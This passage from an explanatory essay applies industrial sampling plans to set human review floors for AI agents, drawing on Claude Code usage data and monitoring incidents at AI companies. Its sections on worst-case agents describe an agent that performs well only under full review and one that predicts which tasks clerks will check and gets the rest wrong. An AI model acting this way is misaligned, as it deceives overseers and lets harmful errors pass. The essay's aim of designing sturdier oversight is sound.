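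Simple rules, such as holding every first encounter or changed bank account for review, don't depend on the agent's judgement. They miss situations that no rule covers, but they still work when the agent is overconfident.

### Combining a trigger with random sampling

If a trigger flags a share r of unfamiliar tasks, and clerks review a random share f of everything it doesn't flag, the share of unfamiliar tasks they review is

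r + (1 − r)f.

With r = 0.8 and f = 0.1, clerks review 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 82% of unfamiliar tasks, compared with 10% under sampling alone. They may still miss errors in the tasks they review. If they catch half of the serious errors they see, they catch 41% of the serious errors in unfamiliar tasks.

The trigger accounts for nearly all the detections here, and it can hold a payment before the money leaves. Sampling adds only two percentage points, but it is still useful because the company doesn't know that r is 0.8. The flagged tasks show how many of the trigger's warnings were false alarms, but not what it missed. Planted test cases can measure r only for kinds of unfamiliarity that somebody has already thought of. Short of waiting for something to go wrong, reviewing a random sample of unflagged tasks is the only way to find the other kinds that the trigger misses.

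Suppose the trigger correctly flags 32 unfamiliar tasks in 1,000, and clerks find no others in a 10% sample of the tasks it didn't flag. The trigger could still have missed many. If it had missed 28, the chance that the sample contained none of them would be

0.9^28 ≈ 5%.

The trigger may therefore have caught only 32 of 60 unfamiliar tasks, or 53%. If the same rates continue for 10,000 tasks and the sample still contains no missed case, there will be 320 flagged tasks and still at most 28 possible misses, which raises the lower limit on the share caught to about 92%. Without sampling, a perfect trigger and one that misses half of the unfamiliar tasks could produce the same log.

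The sample must be random and independent of the agent's confidence, because the company most needs to find the cases that neither the agent nor the trigger flags as unusual. The agent in the 2024 theorem also needs both random questions and questions prompted by the distance rule. The random questions correct its policy even in familiar situations, while the distance rule limits the harm from errors it hasn't yet corrected.

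Each missed case found in the sample can also be used to improve the trigger. If a clerk finds that the agent paid a familiar $6,000 invoice into a new bank account, the company can add the bank account to the features the software compares, and the software will hold the next such payment.

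## How should the amount of review change as the record grows?

People can review less of an agent's routine work as its clean record grows, but the share should not fall to zero, and some changes should bring full review back. Factory inspectors began working out similar rules in the 1940s. Many people who use AI agents today have no such rule and either relax their reviews as they gain experience or accept whatever the software does by default.

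### How users loosen review

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user stops it.

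Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each action in advance and instead watch the agent and step in when necessary. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder work. Some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default they never liked. Programmers can check much of an agent's work by running the code, but Anthropic expects people to loosen review more slowly where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, such as with an unusual tax question.

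The longest turns also got longer. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was steady, without jumps when new models came out, so growing trust may explain part of it. After mid-January the 99.9th percentile fell somewhat, while the number of users was doubling.

In these figures, review loosened as each user gained experience. But on 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had chosen another setting. New users therefore start with the looser setting. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default.

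### How little AI companies review

Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people at leading AI companies examine less than 0.01% of what the companies' internal agents do. The estimate covers only dedicated safety review, so it leaves out, for example, an engineer who reads an agent's code before using it.

The estimate for OpenAI comes from a disclosure that IT Brief UK summarises. Over five months, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of coding sessions by its own agents, and about 1,000 sessions set off moderate alerts that went to people. That is 0.01% of sessions if the total was 10 million, or 0.001% if it was 100 million. Many of the 1,000 came from staff deliberately testing the monitor.

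Pistillo and colleagues estimate the share of Anthropic's transcripts that people read. Monitors flag 100,000 transcripts each week, which Anthropic says is one or two in every thousand, so they calculate a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. The 50 or so that people read are at most 0.0001% of that total. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), a second automated stage filters out false alarms before the remaining cases reach Anthropic's researchers.

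At both companies, AI monitors choose which cases people see, so these reviews can't show how much the monitors miss. A random sample could, but 50 transcripts a week is very few. After a year, people would have read 2,600. If they found nothing wrong, the rule of three would put an upper bound of about 0.12% on the share of bad transcripts. At 50 million transcripts a week, that would still allow about 58,000 bad ones each week.

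Reading transcripts at random would almost certainly have missed incidents as rare as those at Anthropic. In August 2026, the company discovered a cybersecurity incident from January that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier search had missed the transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents it already knew about. The office of US Representative Casar pointed out in a letter to the company that another incident, from April, had gone undetected for roughly three months.

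A more common fault would have been easier to find. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant for internal use, that switched off both the filters and the logging, so flagged messages never reached a reviewer. Checking a random sample of chats to see whether the filters had run could have revealed this early, because the fault affected so many chats.

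### Dodge's sampling rule

Harold Dodge, a pioneer of statistical quality control, published a rule in 1943 for inspecting goods on a production line. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) sets out its steps, which work equally well for an agent's tasks:

1. Review every task until i tasks in a row are clean.
2. Then review only a random share f of the tasks.
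3. When a reviewed task turns out to contain a failure, go back to the first step.

Suppose the company sets i at 50 and f at 10%, and the agent fails on 1% of tasks. Getting 50 clean tasks in a row takes about 65 tasks on average, because a failure sometimes restarts the count. During sampling, clerks find a failure about once in 1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.01) = 1,000 tasks, and review 100 of those. Over the whole cycle, they review 165 of 1,065 tasks, or about 16%. The general formula for the share reviewed is

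f ÷ [f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i],

where p is the failure rate. At a failure rate of 5%, full review lasts about 240 tasks and sampling only about 200, so clerks review 59% of the work. The amount of review adjusts to the agent's quality even though nobody has to estimate the failure rate.

The rule also limits how much bad work gets through. With these settings, the share of all tasks that are bad and go uncorrected peaks at about 2.2%, when the agent's failure rate is about 4%. If the agent fails more often than that, clerks find failures so often that they end up reviewing most of its work.

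This limit holds if the failure rate is constant, tasks are independent, and clerks catch and correct every failure they examine. The rule also reduces review on little evidence. If the invoice agent had worked under it from the start, clerks would have reviewed its first 50 tasks and about 95 of the next 950. If they found no failures in those roughly 145 tasks, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 2% rather than 0.3%.

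Dodge chose f by asking how long a sudden drop in quality could go unnoticed. If the agent's failure rate jumps to 5% and clerks review 10% of tasks, each task has a 0.5% chance of revealing the problem. The company would need about 600 tasks to be 95% sure of finding a failure. That takes six weeks at 20 invoices a day, or twelve weeks if clerks catch only half the failures they examine. To be equally sure within 200 tasks, clerks would have to review about 30% of the work, or 60% at the lower catch rate.

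### An agent that is good only under full review

In *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, Lieberman (1953) dropped the assumption of constant quality and proved that the rule still limits how much bad work passes, though the limit is different. The worst case is an agent that gets everything right under full review and everything wrong during sampling.

With the same settings, clerks review 50 clean tasks and then start sampling. Every task is now bad, so the first one they sample sends them back to full review. With a 10% sample, this takes 10 tasks on average. Clerks catch the last of the 10, and the other 9 pass. The cycle has 60 tasks, so the share that is bad and passes is 9 ÷ 60 = 15%, or in general

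(1/f − 1) ÷ (i + 1/f).

If clerks catch only half of the failures they examine, they need 20 tasks on average to catch one. Nineteen bad tasks then pass in a cycle of 70, or 27%. The table shows the results for larger and smaller samples, with i still at 50.

| Share reviewed during sampling | Worst case if clerks catch every failure | Worst case if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 15% |
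| 10% | 15% | 27% |
| 5% | 27% | 43% |
| 1% | 66% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 98% |

As f approaches zero, the worst case approaches 100%. A longer period of full review can make up for a small sample. With a 1% sample, for example, requiring 560 clean tasks in a row instead of 50 brings the worst case back to 15%. But if the company stops sampling entirely, no failure can send the agent back to full review, however long the first period was. This is a formal argument for a review floor, alongside the more philosophical ones.

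Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, reports a common objection that this calculation treats the process as if an "evil demon" controlled it and was trying to outsmart the inspector, which is hardly realistic in a factory. It is more plausible for an agent that can tell whether its payments are awaiting approval. An agent could also do worse under sampling for an innocent reason. For example, clerks might fill in missing supplier details before the agent sees an invoice during full review, then stop doing so once they only sample. Still, it would be very strange for an agent to get every task wrong as soon as full review ended, so the 15% is an upper limit rather than a forecast.

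The company can lower this ceiling without sampling more. *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, by Derman, Johns and Lieberman, changes what inspectors do when they find a failure. In one version, the clerk draws one task at random from each block of ten. If that task is bad, the clerk also checks the other nine before going back to full review. The worst possible agent would then get three tasks in each block wrong, since more errors would make discovery too likely. The ceiling on bad work that passes falls from 15% to 8.4%. This helps only with errors that the clerk can still reverse, so payments would have to wait until the block was complete.

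### Loosening in stages

Many later plans reduce review step by step. Hryniewicz describes a 1955 plan in which each run of clean results lowers the level of sampling, and a stricter version in which any failure brings back full review.

Suppose the company halves the share it reviews after every 250 clean reviews in a row, with no lowest level. For an agent with a constant failure rate, the share of bad work that passes can't exceed

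1 − 0.5^(1/250) ≈ 0.28%

in the long run, assuming clerks catch every failure they examine. If the agent's failure rate is below 0.28%, review may shrink to almost nothing, but too little of the work is bad to exceed the limit. If the rate is higher, failures keep sending the agent back to full review. An agent that never changes therefore doesn't need a floor. The case for one depends on the chance that the agent, its tasks or its environment will change after review has become very rare.

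The plan counts only tasks that clerks have reviewed. The company's earlier policy also counted tasks that nobody had opened, so it cut review to one task in sixteen after 1,000 tasks. If each stage of the plan requires 250 clean reviews, the stages take 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tasks, so the agent must complete 3,750 tasks before review falls to one in sixteen.

### How large should the floor be?

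If clerks review a share f of the work and have a catch rate of d, they catch each serious error with probability f × d. On average, 1/(fd) errors therefore happen up to and including the first one they catch. If the company can tolerate 20 errors and clerks catch half of those they examine, the floor should be

1 ÷ (20 × 0.5) = 10%.

If reviewers caught only 13.6% of the errors they reviewed, as Anthropic's testers did, the review floor would have to be about 37%. The 5% floor in earlier examples allows 40 errors when reviewers catch half of the errors they review.

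These are averages, and the company could do worse. If clerks review only the 10% floor and catch half the errors in the work they review, there is a 36% chance that they catch none of the first 20 errors and about a 5% chance that they catch none of the first 58. To be 95% sure of catching at least one of the first 20, they would have to review 28% of the work.

The company doesn't know the failure rate, but the formula doesn't require it. The rate affects only how long the errors take to accumulate. At a rate of 0.3%, 20 errors take about 6,700 tasks, which is more than a year's work at 20 invoices a day. At 5%, they take four weeks. At six minutes and $4 per review, as before, a 10% floor costs $400 per 1,000 tasks.

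### Different floors for different stakes

Twenty wrong electricity payments may be a nuisance, while one wrong change to a supplier's bank details could be a disaster. Suppose the company decides that, for each kind of task, it can accept average losses of $5,000 by the time clerks catch the first error. The floor for each kind is then

loss per error ÷ (d × $5,000).

The table uses invented losses and a catch rate of one half.

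| Kind of task | Number per 1,000 tasks | Loss per serious error | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar utility bills | 600 | $50 | 2% |
| Other familiar invoices | 350 | $250 | 10% |
| Invoices with unusual tax treatment | 45 | $1,000 | 40% |
| Changes to bank details | 5 | $50,000 | All of them, with a better check |

Clerks would review 70 of every 1,000 tasks, fewer than the 100 that a flat 10% floor would require, and would spend far more of their time where errors are expensive. Ordinary review would not be enough for changes to bank details, even if clerks examined every one, because on average one bad change would get past them before they caught one, costing ten times the limit. The company would need a check with a higher catch rate, such as telephoning the supplier, or a bank rule that makes the loss impossible.

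Some users of coding agents already vary their review in this way. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he runs Claude Code in auto mode but checks each action himself when the work touches live systems. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic published these interviews to promote auto mode, so they don't show how common such habits are. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

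People may be able to review every irreversible action. In its February study, Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface for developers appeared irreversible, although Claude made that classification without seeing the wider systems involved. In the same data, some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, which suggests that people don't always concentrate on difficult work. Complex tasks aren't necessarily risky, but their many steps make them harder to supervise one action at a time.

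### When to restart full review

Under Dodge's rule, one failure restarts full review. Hryniewicz considers this the rule's weakest point, because inspectors' workload keeps jumping up and down. In a more lenient version from 1951, Dodge and Mary Torrey had inspectors continue sampling after a first failure and return to full review only if a second one followed soon after. That version gave too little protection against a sudden drop in quality, so in another version inspectors also checked the four items after the first failure.

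For the invoice agent, those four checks would reveal only a drastic change. They would have a 19% chance of catching another failure if the agent's failure rate had risen to 5%, and a 94% chance if it had risen to 50%. The softer rules make sense for errors that are easy to correct. After a payment to a fraudster, the company should restart full review immediately, at least for every task where the same cause could lead to another failure.

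A bad agent can also leave full review by luck. An agent that fails on 3% of tasks needs about 120 tasks on average to complete 50 in a row without a failure. Hryniewicz describes a stricter rule, proposed by Yuri Belyaev in 1975, in which each failure during full review adds 50 tasks to the number remaining. If an agent fails on more than 2% of tasks, this number grows faster than the agent can reduce it, so in the long run the agent remains under full review.

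Claude Code also restarts human review, asking the user for approval again if its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. Failures that the classifier doesn't recognise don't count towards either limit. Review also returns to people, who did much worse than the classifier in Anthropic's experiment, though a user who has just seen three blocked actions may be more alert than those testers were.

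Some events should restart full review before anyone finds a failure, because they make the old record a poor guide. The company can limit the restart to the tasks that the event affects:

- After a new model or a change in how the agent stores its notes, clerks review all types of task.
- After a higher payment limit or a new permission, they review the tasks that use it.
- After a change in tax law, they review the invoices it covers.
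- After an acquisition, they review the types of task it brings.

The company also has to decide which clean tasks count towards ending the restart. After a model update, the next 50 tasks might be mostly rent and electricity bills, which reveal little about how the agent handles foreign tax. It would be better to require a set number of clean tasks in each group. Rare groups would then stay under full review for a long time, but that adds little work because they contain few tasks.

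Restarting full review also requires people with time to do it. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people continued to read 50 cases a week, clearing the backlog would take years, though they add that staff could probably work faster in an emergency. In a real incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Full review of 20 invoices a day takes about two hours, so the company should decide in advance who will do it.

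### Random or regular reviews?

Hryniewicz lists three ways to take the sample in Dodge's rule. Inspectors can give every item the same chance of selection, take every nth item, or draw one at random from each block of n. The best choice depends on what the company wants to find.

Regular checks find a lasting error, such as a wrong tax code in the agent's settings, sooner than randomly timed checks do. With a check every 18 tasks, the error stands for 9 tasks on average. If each task instead has a 1 in 18 chance of prompting a check, the average is about 18, because the gaps are uneven and an error is more likely to begin in a long gap than in a short one. Checking at one random moment in each block of 18 tasks is nearly as fast as a regular schedule, at about 10.5 tasks. There is little need to make checks for this kind of error unpredictable, because the tax code stays wrong whether or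 not the agent knows when the clerk will look.

Regular checks work badly if the agent's behaviour depends on whether a check is coming. If clerks open every tenth payment and the agent can predict which one, it could handle that one correctly and get the other 90% wrong without the clerks ever finding a failure. Lieberman's 15% holds only because the agent in his worst case can't tell which tasks the clerks will sample.

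A regular sample can be unrepresentative even without such behaviour. If the agent handles 20 invoices a day and a clerk opens every twentieth, the clerk may always see the first invoice of the day. Drawing finished tasks at random avoids both problems. The company can also check the settings regularly and do extra checks on known dates, such as the day a new tax law takes effect.

### Do floors waste attention, or does review loosen too fast?

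Anthropic argues in its February study that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It also thinks current models could handle more autonomy than users give them. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The agent may have needed fewer interventions because it improved, so these figures don't show that reducing review was harmless.

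For familiar electricity bills, a 10% floor would be a poor use of clerks' time. If the agent's true failure rate is 0.03% and clerks catch half of the errors they examine, they need about 6,700 reviews to catch one error. At six minutes each, those reviews take about 670 hours, and clerks who almost never see an error are likely to become less attentive.

But Anthropic objects to approving every action, which a floor doesn't require. The floor is also mainly there to help clerks notice change. If the failure rate jumps to 5%, they need only about 40 reviews, or four hours of work, to catch an error. Without a floor, they would have to rely on a trigger, a complaint or an audit to learn that anything had changed.

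The opposite worry is that people loosen review without evidence to justify it. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code, and users can write them without first measuring a failure rate.

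Companies also face pressure to move quickly. Pistillo and colleagues point out that once agents do most of a job, the remaining human steps slow down the rest, so companies are increasingly tempted to remove them. They cite Anthropic's estimate that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026. Anthropic also said it had not extensively tested the human review step in its monitoring. Without knowing what share of errors reviewers catch, nobody can calculate how many errors a given amount of review would let through.

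*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from its capability. The invoice company could apply this by writing down, before the agent starts work, how many clean reviews each reduction in review requires and which events reverse it. A manager tired of approving payments would then have to change a written rule to reduce review early.

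For an agent whose provider can replace the model at any time, reducing review too fast is probably more dangerous than reviewing too much, partly because it is harder to notice. A company that sets its minimum review rate too high will see hundreds of hours of review that found nothing, and can lower the rate. But if it reduces review too fast, the record may still look clean because nobody checks the tasks that contain the errors.
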